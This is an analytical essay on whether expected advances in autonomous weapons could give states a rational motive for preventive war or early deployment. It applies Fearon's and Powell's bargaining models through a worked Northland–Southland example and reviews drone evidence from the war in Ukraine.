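# Expected Advances in Autonomous Weapons and the Incentive for Preventive War

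## Autonomous weapons and the idea of preventive war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. Governments expect autonomous weapons to improve quickly. A state that believes a rival's future drones or robotic vessels will shift the balance of power in the rival's favour may therefore see a reason to fight before that happens, or to rush its own weapons into service. Whether that could ever be a good reason is a question for the theory of war, which predates autonomous weapons.

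US military plans reflect an expectation that autonomous weapons will advance. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes Replicator, a Pentagon programme for swarms of AI-based weapons, as the promise of a drastic shift in warfare within a few years. In the autumn of 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo with deadlines followed two months later. Such plans are weak evidence of what the weapons will do but better evidence of what planners expect, and a decision to attack early would rest on expectations.

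### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can watch it and call it off, as long as it can fire without the supervisor's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by an officer is therefore semi-autonomous, no matter how advanced its guidance is.

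With a remotely piloted drone, a person chooses the target and fires over a radio link. The size of a drone force therefore depends on the supply of operators, and jamming can disrupt the link. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons could avoid both limits.

Software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets to a commander differs from an autonomous weapon, since a person still decides and a separate weapon fires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that AI already automates or advises on such steps in the war in Iran, and that the Pentagon's categories do not clearly cover AI agents that plan operations alongside commanders.

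An autonomous weapon does not need artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The same machine can often serve as either an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack. A military could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its orders and perhaps some settings. American policy does not forbid this outright. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that no US rule requires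 a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although officials and commentators often cite one. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase without an agreed meaning. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so this wording may change.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

Northland and Southland, two invented countries, both want a river valley on their border. Northland would probably win a war today. It learns that in three years Southland's factories will be producing thousands of autonomous drones, after which Southland would probably win. Southland's army is in its barracks, and nobody expects it to attack. If Northland invades now, it starts a preventive war.

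A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. Suppose the drones are already loaded at the border, Northland's spies report that a launch is planned for dawn, and Northland strikes at midnight. Northland thinks war is hours away and wants to strike first. In the preventive case, it attacks even though it could have had years of peace.

Governments have a motive to blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive war. Most international lawyers consider a preventive war illegal without UN Security Council approval, so leaders tend to call their attacks preemptive whether or not the threat is imminent. Israeli officials did so in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran to keep it from developing nuclear weapons.

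Northland is the declining state because its chance of winning a war is expected to fall, and Southland is the rising state. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. Southland may never attack. In three years it will ask for the valley, and Northland will hand it over, because it would probably lose a war if it refused.

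### Why war is a puzzle for rational states

Losing the valley would be bad for Northland, but a war would be bad for both countries because it would kill people and destroy some of what they are fighting over. Both governments know this beforehand, so there ought to be some settlement that reflects each side's chances of winning and avoids the war.

Fearon illustrates the point with an example in which two players can split $100 in any way they agree on. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player, because half of $100 is $50 and the fight costs $20. Both players would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Such splits exist because the players together save $40 by not fighting, and this saving is the bargaining surplus.

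Several familiar explanations of war fail against this example. Each side's expectation that it will gain more from war than it loses is not enough to explain fighting, because a player who values the fight at $30 also gains from it but would still rather have $45 without one. The absence of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when war harms them both. Fearon makes the same objection to the usual argument for preventive war, arguing that an expected shift in power is not by itself enough to make war rational. Southland does not want to be invaded while it is weak, so it has every reason to offer Northland something, now and in later years, that would make an invasion not worth the trouble.

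Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that leaders do not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a sure half. The states must be able to divide what is in dispute, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor. He sets aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the losses, though he thinks both matter in practice.

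Divisibility looks like the weakest of these, since some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that the two sides could draw lots for such a prize instead of fighting. If one side would have a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, they could draw lots at the same odds and keep whatever the war would have destroyed. But the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway. Powell compares this with arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if it is binding. He therefore treats a dispute over an indivisible prize as another case in which nobody can enforce a promise.

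### Private information and commitment problems

Two standard answers to the puzzle remain. One is private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other does not. In the $100 example, if both players feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could in principle compare notes and discover that at least one of them is wrong, but each has an incentive to exaggerate to get a better deal, so neither can take the other's word. A state that explains how it plans to win may also spoil the plan, and secrecy about weapons makes these problems worse.

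The other answer is the commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep the deal once it has the power to break it. Suppose Southland tries to prevent an invasion by offering to leave Northland most of the valley for good. Both know that in three years Southland will be strong enough to demand better terms, and that Northland will have to grant them because it would probably lose a war. No court or higher power can hold Southland to its promise, so it can credibly offer only what it can hand over now, which is at most the entire valley for three years. If Northland values even that less than its present chance of winning the valley permanently, it does better to attack.

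The two governments agree about who would win a war today and who would win one later, and each understands that the other would rather avoid fighting. Neither is especially wicked. Fearon attributes the distrust to the situation, because Southland will later have a reason to break its word, whatever its leaders now intend. He adds that Northland also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight rather than yield in three years, Southland's new strength would win no concessions, and Northland would have no reason to start a preventive war.

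Real crises usually involve both problems, but resolving one does not necessarily resolve the other. Powell uses the approach of the Second World War to show this. Through the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it made concessions partly to find out. It moved towards war as it grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. If missing information had been the only problem, better information should have led to a settlement instead. Similarly, inspectors who counted Southland's drones accurately would correct a misunderstanding about them, but their count would not make Southland's promises believable and might confirm Northland's fears.

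### Attacking early and deploying early

A state that expects to fall behind in autonomous weapons might attack its rival before the rival's new forces are ready, either by invading or by striking the factories, laboratories and bases those forces depend on. Or it might choose early deployment, fielding a weapon before testing it as fully as it would otherwise wish, to gain a lead or deny one to the rival. Early deployment is much less drastic, and a government can adopt it without deciding on war. But a poorly tested weapon may fail or hit the wrong target, and deploying it early may also give the rival a reason to attack. If Northland rushes its drones into service, Southland will see power shifting sooner than it had planned for, and may now have its own motive for preventive war.

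For the preventive argument to apply to autonomous weapons, four conditions must hold:

- The shift in power must be large, and it must come fast. The yardstick is the bargaining surplus. Powell shows that the inability to make binding promises leads to fighting when power moves, from one round of bargaining to the next, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. A slow drift, or a small gain in a very destructive war, leaves room for a deal.
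- The declining state must expect the shift in advance, while there is still time to act. A breakthrough that nobody foresaw cannot cause a preventive war. A breakthrough that never arrives can, if enough people believed in it.
- The two sides must be unable to bargain the shift away. They would escape the problem if the rising state could limit its own new strength in a way the other could rely on, or hand over something of lasting military value. No treaty does this for autonomous weapons at present. A UN arms conference in November 2026 did not agree a mandate for one, because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).
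- An attack must work, at a cost the attacker can bear. Much of the theory takes the first half of this for granted. In Fearon's model the winner of a war settles the issue as it likes for all later periods. A real attacker might knock out a factory and find it rebuilt within a year, or might face nuclear retaliation.

A state needs weaker grounds to be tempted into deploying autonomous weapons early than into starting a preventive war. It is enough that a lead seems worth having and that the state cannot rely on its rival's restraint. Early deployment also doesn't require conquering enemy territory.

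War would not be certain even if all four conditions held. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like those Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining any single war to explaining why a coin toss came up heads. Fearon doubts that preventive motives often cause wars on their own. He thinks it more likely that they make leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that has other causes.

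### Which research bears on the question

There appears to be little direct work on whether expected advances in autonomous weapons could justify or provoke a preventive war. The formal theory of preventive war is well developed, but it has mostly been applied to the spread of nuclear weapons and to rivals whose economies grow at different rates. Some models have little to do with weapons. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), for example, a declining state can maintain a trade barrier against a rising one, which shrinks the wealth the two have to divide and so may weaken the motive to attack.

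Writing on autonomous weapons discusses the risk of war, but usually for reasons other than a preventive motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that an aggressive state could attack without endangering its own soldiers and would face less scrutiny at home. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* raises a similar concern that wars will become politically easier once the aggressor no longer loses lives. This argument is about the attacker's losses in a war today, and it would apply even if nobody expected the balance of power to change. In Fearon's account, lower losses for the attacker do not create a commitment problem by themselves, but they narrow the range of workable deals, so a smaller shift in power is enough to create one.

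Other research examines what states might do if a rival seemed close to building AGI, meaning AI that could outdo people at most intellectual tasks. Such AI might let the rival dominate every kind of military competition at once. That is a far larger advantage than better drones would give, so conclusions about AGI do not automatically apply to autonomous weapons. The two literatures overlap in places. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, cites both Fearon's article and a study of how to govern autonomous weapon systems.

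The formal theory can be applied to autonomous weapons because its logic does not depend on why power shifts. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. But the theory cannot predict how large or how fast the shift would be. Autonomous weapons might change a state's chance of winning by two percentage points or by thirty, and over two years or twenty, depending on the weapons and the armed forces that use them.

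## How an expected loss of power can make war rational

A large enough coming shift in power can make war rational. How large it must be depends on the rising state's current chance of winning a war (p), the expected increase in that chance (Δ), the share of the stakes that a war would destroy (d), and how much both states value the next period relative to this one (δ). Powell's model, which builds on Fearon's, combines these quantities with little more than arithmetic. Northland and Southland can again serve as the two states.

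### What each side could get by fighting

The river valley on their border yields benefits worth 1 every period, forever. A period is the time between rounds of bargaining, taken here to be a year. Both countries value a benefit due next year at nine tenths of the same benefit today, so δ is 0.9. The valley's benefits, from this year onward, are therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10 today.

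Powell treats war as a lottery. The winner takes the valley permanently, the loser gets nothing, and the fighting destroys a share d of everything the valley would have yielded. Let d be 0.1, and let Southland, the rising state, start with a 0.3 chance of winning. If the two countries fight today, Northland can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) = 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3

and Southland can expect 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7. These add up to 9. The missing 1 is the bargaining surplus, which a war would destroy.

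Either government can choose to fight, so neither will accept a peace worth less to it than these amounts. As long as the odds stay the same, a deal is possible, because both countries would prefer a lasting division that gives Northland between 63 and 73 per cent of the valley over war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, shows that his general condition for costly conflict can hold only if something changes between one round of bargaining and the next.

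### What the rising state can credibly promise

Now both governments learn that Southland's autonomous drones will enter service next year and raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. Once they are in service, Southland could expect to get 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 by fighting.

Southland wants to avoid an attack this year, so it offers as much as it can. It can hand over the whole valley for the year, which is worth 1 to Northland. It can also promise Northland a generous share from next year onwards, but nobody would believe a promise that left Southland with less than 5.4, because by then it could get that much by force. Of the 10 that the valley will be worth next year, at most 4.6 remains for Northland, and 4.6 a year from now is worth 4.14 today. The best peace that Northland can count on is therefore worth

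1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ) = 1 + 4.14 = 5.14.

Fighting now is worth 6.3, so Northland attacks.

Southland would make up the difference of 1.16 if it could, because a binding deal that gave Northland 6.3 would leave Southland with 3.7, one point more than it would get from war. But it has nothing more to hand over this year. Powell's 2004 article treats this limit on immediate transfers as part of the problem, along with the shift in power and the lack of binding promises. The two might avoid war if Southland could borrow against its future strength or give Northland something else that it valued immediately.

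The figure of 5.14 is, if anything, too high an estimate of what peace is worth to Northland, because it assumes that Northland will capture the whole bargaining surplus even after the drones arrive. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state, here Southland, makes the offers and would leave Northland only the 3.6 it could then get by fighting. Peace would then be worth 4.24 to Northland today. Southland therefore runs a greater risk of attack if it has a reputation for driving hard bargains.

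### How large the shift must be

Powell's condition for war compares the shift in power with the bargaining surplus. Write M for what a state can secure by fighting and B for the total value of the valley. War follows if

δM(rising, next year) − M(rising, now) > B − [M(rising, now) + M(declining, now)].

In the example, the left side is 4.86 − 2.7 = 2.16, and the right side is 1. Rearranging the inequality shows why no division of the valley can satisfy both Northland and Southland. Northland can secure 6.3 by fighting today, and Southland can secure 4.86, in today's terms, by fighting next year. These amounts add up to 11.16, but the valley is worth only 10.

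For very patient states, whose δ is close to 1, the condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting at today's odds instead of next year's, and the right side is what the war destroys. If a war destroys a tenth of the stakes, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it destroys a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys two fifths, about 67. Once d reaches one half, no shift can satisfy the condition, because a state's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points. Southland's chance starts at 0.3 and can rise by at most 70 points, so no shift is enough once war destroys about 41 per cent of the stakes. A war that both sides expected to turn nuclear would probably fail to meet the condition, however good the rival's drones were going to be.

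The less states value the future, the larger the shift in power must be to cause a war. With δ at 0.9, the threshold in the example is about 16 points instead of 11. If Northland and Southland valued next year at less than about 0.69 of this year, even the 30-point shift would not cause a war, because Northland would care too little about its future weakness. Concern for the future makes war more likely here, although political scientists usually expect it to help states cooperate, since each then has more to lose from a breakdown in relations.

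These thresholds depend on how the model represents the costs of war. Fearon has each side pay a fixed cost once, where Powell has war destroy a share of the benefits in every later period. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), restates Fearon's condition, which in the notation used here is

δ(p + Δ) − p > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is the declining state's cost of fighting. As the states become more patient, the right side shrinks towards zero, and almost any lasting shift is enough for war. A one-off cost hardly matters to someone who is thinking about an endless future. Powell makes this criticism of a related model of Fearon's and considers a lasting loss the more natural assumption. The choice between them matters in practice. A bombed factory that reopens in two years is closer to Fearon's fixed cost, while dead citizens and ruined land are closer to Powell's destroyed share.

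### Shifts that take several years

A new weapon seldom changes the balance of power in a single year. If Southland's chance of winning rises to 0.6 in three equal steps, it can hand over the whole valley for three years before it becomes strong enough to insist on its 5.4. Northland can then get up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 from peace, plus 4.6 discounted over three years, for a total of 6.06.

| How Southland's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | Most that peace can offer Northland | Value to Northland of fighting now |
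|---|---|---|
| All at once, next year | 5.14 | 6.3 |
| Three equal yearly steps | 6.06 | 6.3 |
| Six equal yearly steps | 7.13 | 6.3 |

The figure for six steps is slightly too high. Partway through such a long build-up, Southland would do better to fight than to keep waiting with nothing, so Northland would have to return some of the valley early. This lowers the figure to 7.05, at which peace is still possible.

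The three-step case ends in war, even though no single step is large enough to meet Powell's condition. In the first year, the discounted increase in what Southland can get by fighting is only 0.54, less than the surplus of 1, and the later increases are even smaller. Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary. The political scientist Colin Krainin showed more generally that slower shifts can also cause war if they persist, because the declining state considers its whole decline and not just the next step.

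Under Krainin's result, whether a shift is fast enough to cause war depends on how much of the future Northland would discount before the shift is complete. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) describes the standard theory as requiring a shift so rapid that no negotiation can take place before it is over. But Northland and Southland could negotiate in every year of the three-step build-up, and it would not help them. If both countries discount by a tenth a year, a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.6 causes war when it takes less than about three and a half years, however often they negotiate. If they discount by a twentieth a year, the limit is a little over seven years.

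In this example, Northland has a reason to attack only at the start of the build-up. If it lets the first of the three years pass, its chance of winning falls to 0.6, and a war is then worth 5.4, less than the 5.63 it can get from the best available peace. Its government therefore has little time to find out whether its forecast was right before deciding whether to attack.

Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth shifts military power quickly enough to cause wars through this mechanism, though he added in his 2004 article that it is very hard to identify plausible values for such simple models. Krainin's result weakens that doubt, because uneven growth over a decade could matter even if no single year's growth did.

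### Why a temporary lead can be worse than a permanent one

Southland has not attacked in the example so far, and if Northland keeps the peace, it never has to fight. But it ends up with at most 46 per cent of the valley, when it could have held out for at least 63 per cent had the odds stayed the same. Fearon's declining state fears this kind of bad peace, so sincere assurances that Southland has no plans to invade would not remove Northland's motive for war.

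This holds when power moves in only one direction. A state that falls behind in new weapons often catches up. Suppose Southland's chance of winning rises to 0.6 in four equal yearly steps. If the rise is permanent, Northland can get 6.46 from peace, slightly more than the 6.3 it would get from fighting, so a deal is possible. Now suppose Northland will have its own drones one year after Southland peaks, which will return Southland's chance to 0.3.

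At its peak, Southland becomes the declining state. Fighting then would be worth 5.4 to it, while the best peace would be worth only 4.33, because it would give Southland the whole valley for one year and after that only what Northland could not take by force. Southland will therefore attack at its peak, and Northland can work this out in advance. Waiting is worth at most 5.80 to Northland today, since it can hold the valley for four years at best and must then fight a war worth 3.6 to it. Attacking a year from now is worth 6.06 and attacking now is worth 6.3, so Northland attacks now. The war happens because the lead is temporary, and a permanent lead would not have caused it. If the lead were to fade over six years instead of one, Southland would have no reason to fight at its peak, and the danger of war would disappear.

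*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) presents the best-known model of this situation. Two states, A and B, may each acquire a new military technology, and whether either does so in a given period is random. The advantage can go first to one state and then to the other, whereas earlier models of preventive war assumed that power would always shift towards the same state and that everyone knew when.

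They begin with the case in which A has the weapon and B does not. Let p₁₀ be A's chance of winning while it alone has the weapon, p₁₁ its chance once both have it, and λ the probability that B acquires it in the next period. War costs the two states c₁ and c₂ in every later period. A attacks if

p₁₀ − c₁ + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p₁₀ − p₁₁) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(c₁ + c₂).

War is possible only if the expected loss of power, p₁₀ − p₁₁, is larger than the combined cost of war and is likely enough to come soon. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 while only A has the weapon and 0.5 once B has it too, each side's cost of war is 0.05, and δ is 0.9. A then attacks if B has more than about a 14 per cent chance of acquiring the weapon in the next period. Below that, A prefers to keep the peace and benefit from its lead while it lasts.

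If B's chance of success grows over time, A may watch and wait until B seems close, since waiting postpones the losses and expense of war. In the three-step example, Northland had to attack at once or not at all, because a gradual build-up weakens the declining state every year it waits. A breakthrough doesn't weaken A until it happens, and then it is too late to attack. Waiting is still risky, because B may succeed earlier than A expected and has good reason to hide its progress.

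When neither state has the weapon yet, Bas and Coe find that war depends on the expected shift in power and on the surplus that the threatened state can hope for from peace after the weapon arrives. The expected shift is an average over the possibilities that A gets the weapon first, that B does, and that both get it together. If the threatened state expects a war after the weapon arrives, it can hope for no surplus and has less reason to wait. Historians and political scientists had long claimed that fear of a future war can motivate a preventive one, but earlier formal models had not produced this result. Bas and Coe also find cases in which the states would fight before either had the weapon, even though they would have stayed at peace once one of them had it.

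Bas and Coe's simplest illustration is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, northern Maori tribes acquired muskets from European ships and attacked tribes that had none. The wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes expected their neighbours to get muskets soon and fought while their advantage lasted. That is plausible, but muskets also made conquest easier, so the armed tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their lead.

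### Laboratory tests

It is hard to use real wars to test whether concern for the future leads to preventive attacks, because nobody can measure how much a leader cares about the future. Tingley controlled this in the laboratory. In 2009 he recruited 72 students and paired them anonymously at computers to divide a prize worth 1. Player A offered player B a share. If B accepted, they divided the prize and might play another round. If B refused, each paid 0.2 and a lottery awarded the whole prize to one of them for that round and every later one. B's chance of winning the lottery was 70 per cent in the first round and 30 per cent from the second round on, so B represented the declining state, and refusing the first offer was the equivalent of preventive war.

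Tingley varied only the probability that a game would continue after each round. For half the students it was 0.7, and Fearon's model predicts that B will refuse every first offer, even the entire prize. For the other half it was 0.3, and the model predicts that A will offer 0.73 and B will accept. Each student played everyone else in the session once, then played them all again. Students received a $10 fee plus a dollar per point from one of the two passes, chosen at random.

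In the first pass, the students refused first offers at almost the same rate in both groups, 54 per cent when the game was likely to continue and 55 per cent when it was not. In the second pass, the rates were 63 and 51 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much larger for generous offers. When A offered 0.7 or more in the second pass, B refused 61 per cent of the time if the game was likely to continue and 35 per cent if it was not. Tingley attributes the change between passes to learning. He also ran the game in a course on game theory, where students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were about 9 per cent more likely to refuse, but the margin of error included no effect.

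The direction of the result supports the theory, but the theory's exact predictions did poorly. In the group that should have settled, the average offer was only 0.63 even in the second pass, and B turned down a third of the generous offers. In the group that should always have fought, B accepted about four in ten generous offers. Every pair faced the same shift in power, so the experiment cannot show whether a smaller shift would have led to fewer refusals. A higher chance of continuing also made the fixed cost of fighting smaller relative to the value of the game. That cost, 0.2, was about 6 per cent of the expected value of the longer games and 14 per cent of the shorter ones. Fearon's theory includes this effect, but the effect makes it harder to tell how much the students were thinking about their future weakness.

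McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which open conflict changes the two sides' later positions and a settlement does not. In their experiment, subjects also chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. Two independent experiments make it more credible that people can follow this logic, at least when they are told the exact odds, but no government considering war has that information.

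### If the shift is uncertain

The example has so far assumed that Northland knows the drones will work. Suppose instead that they might fail, and that if they do, Southland will never catch up. In peace, Northland could then get 4.6 from next year if the drones work and 7.3 if they don't. With even odds, peace is worth about 6.36 to Northland today, slightly more than fighting. Northland would attack only if it thought the chance of the drones working was above 52 per cent. Uncertainty reduces the motive for war here because it reduces the expected shift in power.

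Bas and Coe expect few preventive wars when nobody knows what the next important weapon will be, since most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. The danger is greater when states know which weapon is coming and can estimate its effects, perhaps because they have seen others use it. Autonomous weapons fall between these two situations. Governments know that better ones are coming and have seen early versions in combat, but they know much less about how later versions will change the balance.

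The models of Fearon and Powell also treat the shift in power as outside the two states' control. As Tingley notes, however, Thomas Chadefaux has shown that the commitment problem can disappear if the states can bargain over power itself.

### If leaders and their countries want different things

So far Northland has acted as if it were one person. Powell shows that war can also result from a power struggle within a state, even when two unified states would have kept the peace. A ruling faction chooses between war and a settlement, and whichever faction holds power afterwards must give the other a minimum share of the country's wealth. If victory would help the ruling faction stay in power, it may prefer a large share of what survives a war to an uncertain share of the greater wealth of a country at peace. The opposition would be better off promising the ruling faction more than the minimum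 in exchange for peace, but it cannot be held to that promise once it governs.

Even a modest improvement in the rulers' chance of keeping office can make war rational. Suppose that Northland has a 0.7 chance of winning, war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and the faction out of power always receives a fifth of the country's wealth. Northland's rulers expect an even chance of keeping office if they settle. If victory would raise that chance to 64 per cent, Powell's condition implies that no settlement acceptable to Southland will satisfy them. This is true even if the balance of power between the two countries stays the same. A government that cites a rival's future drones as its reason for war may therefore be fighting to stay in office, and its speeches could be the same in either case.

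Powell identifies another motive for war that requires no loss of power. In the basic models, arming is free. But a state that could deter its rival indefinitely might find this so expensive that it would rather fight once and save the money afterwards. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union for ever might "drive us to war". Powell observes that Eisenhower apparently thought deterrence would work but worried about paying for it. An open-ended race in autonomous weapons could create the same motive, even between rivals who kept pace with each other.

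### If victory does not settle the matter

Most wars end without the total military victory that the basic model assumes. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67, or 64 per cent, ended without one. In their view, the theory does not explain why two states that went to war because one could not trust the other's promises would trust a peace agreement while both could still fight.

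The calculation also depends on how long the results of a war last. Suppose the winner holds the valley for only a few years, after which Southland gets its drones anyway and the two countries divide what is left in the same proportions as in the best peace, 46 to 54. If Northland doesn't attack, it gets the peace worth 5.14, in which the drones arrive next year. An attack is then worthwhile only if its results last at least six years. If they last five, Northland is slightly worse off than if it had accepted its decline.

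In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model of how fighting could end a commitment problem, war is a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. Either side can gain by attacking while the other is unprepared, and peace holds only if each can threaten a response damaging enough to deter an attack. At first these threats are not believable, because both sides would want to settle quickly once a war had begun. Fighting uses up resources and leaves less to gain from continuing, until at certain points neither side wants to break a truce. By then both may be worse off than if they had given up the entire prize at the start.

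Their model explains how exhausted enemies might stop fearing a surprise attack, but it is less reassuring to a state that fears a rival's future weapons. A ceasefire after several exhausting battles would not stop Southland from finishing its drones unless the war had destroyed the means to build them or the agreement gave Northland a way to prevent it.

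## How far and how fast autonomous weapons could shift military power

In the example, drones raised Southland's chance of winning by 30 percentage points in a year, but that figure was an assumption. Nobody has measured such a shift for a real weapon. Armies count hits, casualties and ground taken, and converting these into a chance of winning requires a further assumption. Economists who study conflict often make the simple assumption that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined fighting strength. A state three sevenths as strong as its rival would then have a 30 per cent chance.

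| Growth in the rising state's strength relative to its rival | New chance if it began at 30% | New chance if it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter stronger | 35% | 56% |
| Half as strong again | 39% | 60% |
| Twice as strong | 46% | 67% |
| Three and a half times as strong | 60% | 78% |

By this formula, Southland would have to double its relative strength within a year to reach the 16-point shift at which war became rational in the example. The formula is crude. It ignores geography and allies, and a smaller improvement would be enough if greater strength raises the odds of winning more steeply than it assumes. But it does show that an advance that doubles both sides' strength leaves the odds unchanged.

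Drones, most of them flown by people, changed how both armies in Ukraine fight within three years but gave neither a decisive advantage. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, estimates that drones inflicted under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80 per cent by 2025. Ukraine and Russia both went from making thousands of drones a year to making millions.

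### Operation under jamming

Many of those drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching a video feed. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last few hundred metres, and it can also make satellite-guided weapons miss. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

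A drone that can finish its attack without a link to its operator avoids much of this problem. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the report found that software that flies the final approach raises an FPV drone's hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial, and manufacturers have a reason to be optimistic.

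This is the largest benefit of machine guidance that anyone has quantified, but most of the drones involved are semi-autonomous, since a pilot picks the target before the software takes over. Both armies also fly piloted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to steer, and Russian models usually reach 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports put the limit at 65. At short range, an autonomous drone should therefore be compared with a piloted one on a cable, and its advantage over that is much smaller.

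Software matters more at longer range. The American-made Hornet, which costs under $10,000 to produce, is one of a class of drones that can fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on a target semi-autonomously. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 alone. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, attributes Ukraine's recent advances, including the recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely to the growth of its drone operations. These advances reversed the trend of 2025, but the February gain was less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 45,000 square miles Russia holds, about a fifth of Ukraine. Greater production and strikes on Russian radars also contributed, and nobody has separated out the contribution of autonomy.

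Weapons that choose their own targets have only begun to appear. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts think no human was guiding it, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Drones of this type had a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it picked out an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, although reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones.

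Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test as early as about 2024. These cases show that such weapons work at least some of the time, but not yet whether they do better than a drone whose pilot has chosen the target.

### Fewer operators and more weapons

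Autonomy could also let each pilot direct more drones. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, trained on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, lets several drones coordinate their routes and timing. Kostiuk and colleagues found that units using it typically fly three to eight at once. Soldiers at the front doubt that much larger groups will work soon, because the drones need reliable links to one another and crowded networks break down.

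Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that large swarms could attack from many directions at once and repair their own communications. He thinks 10,000 drones that cooperate would be far more powerful than 10,000 that each hunt alone. He expects this shift over the next several decades. Rapid progress in AI would only partly shorten that timeline, because armies also need time to reorganise.

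Mass production has so far mattered more than swarming. Ukraine made over 2 million FPV drones in 2024 and an estimated 4 million robotic and autonomous systems of all kinds in 2025. Horowitz and colleagues expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. Better guidance would seem to multiply the effect of these numbers. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that a million AI-assisted drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would easily increase killing power twelve-fold.

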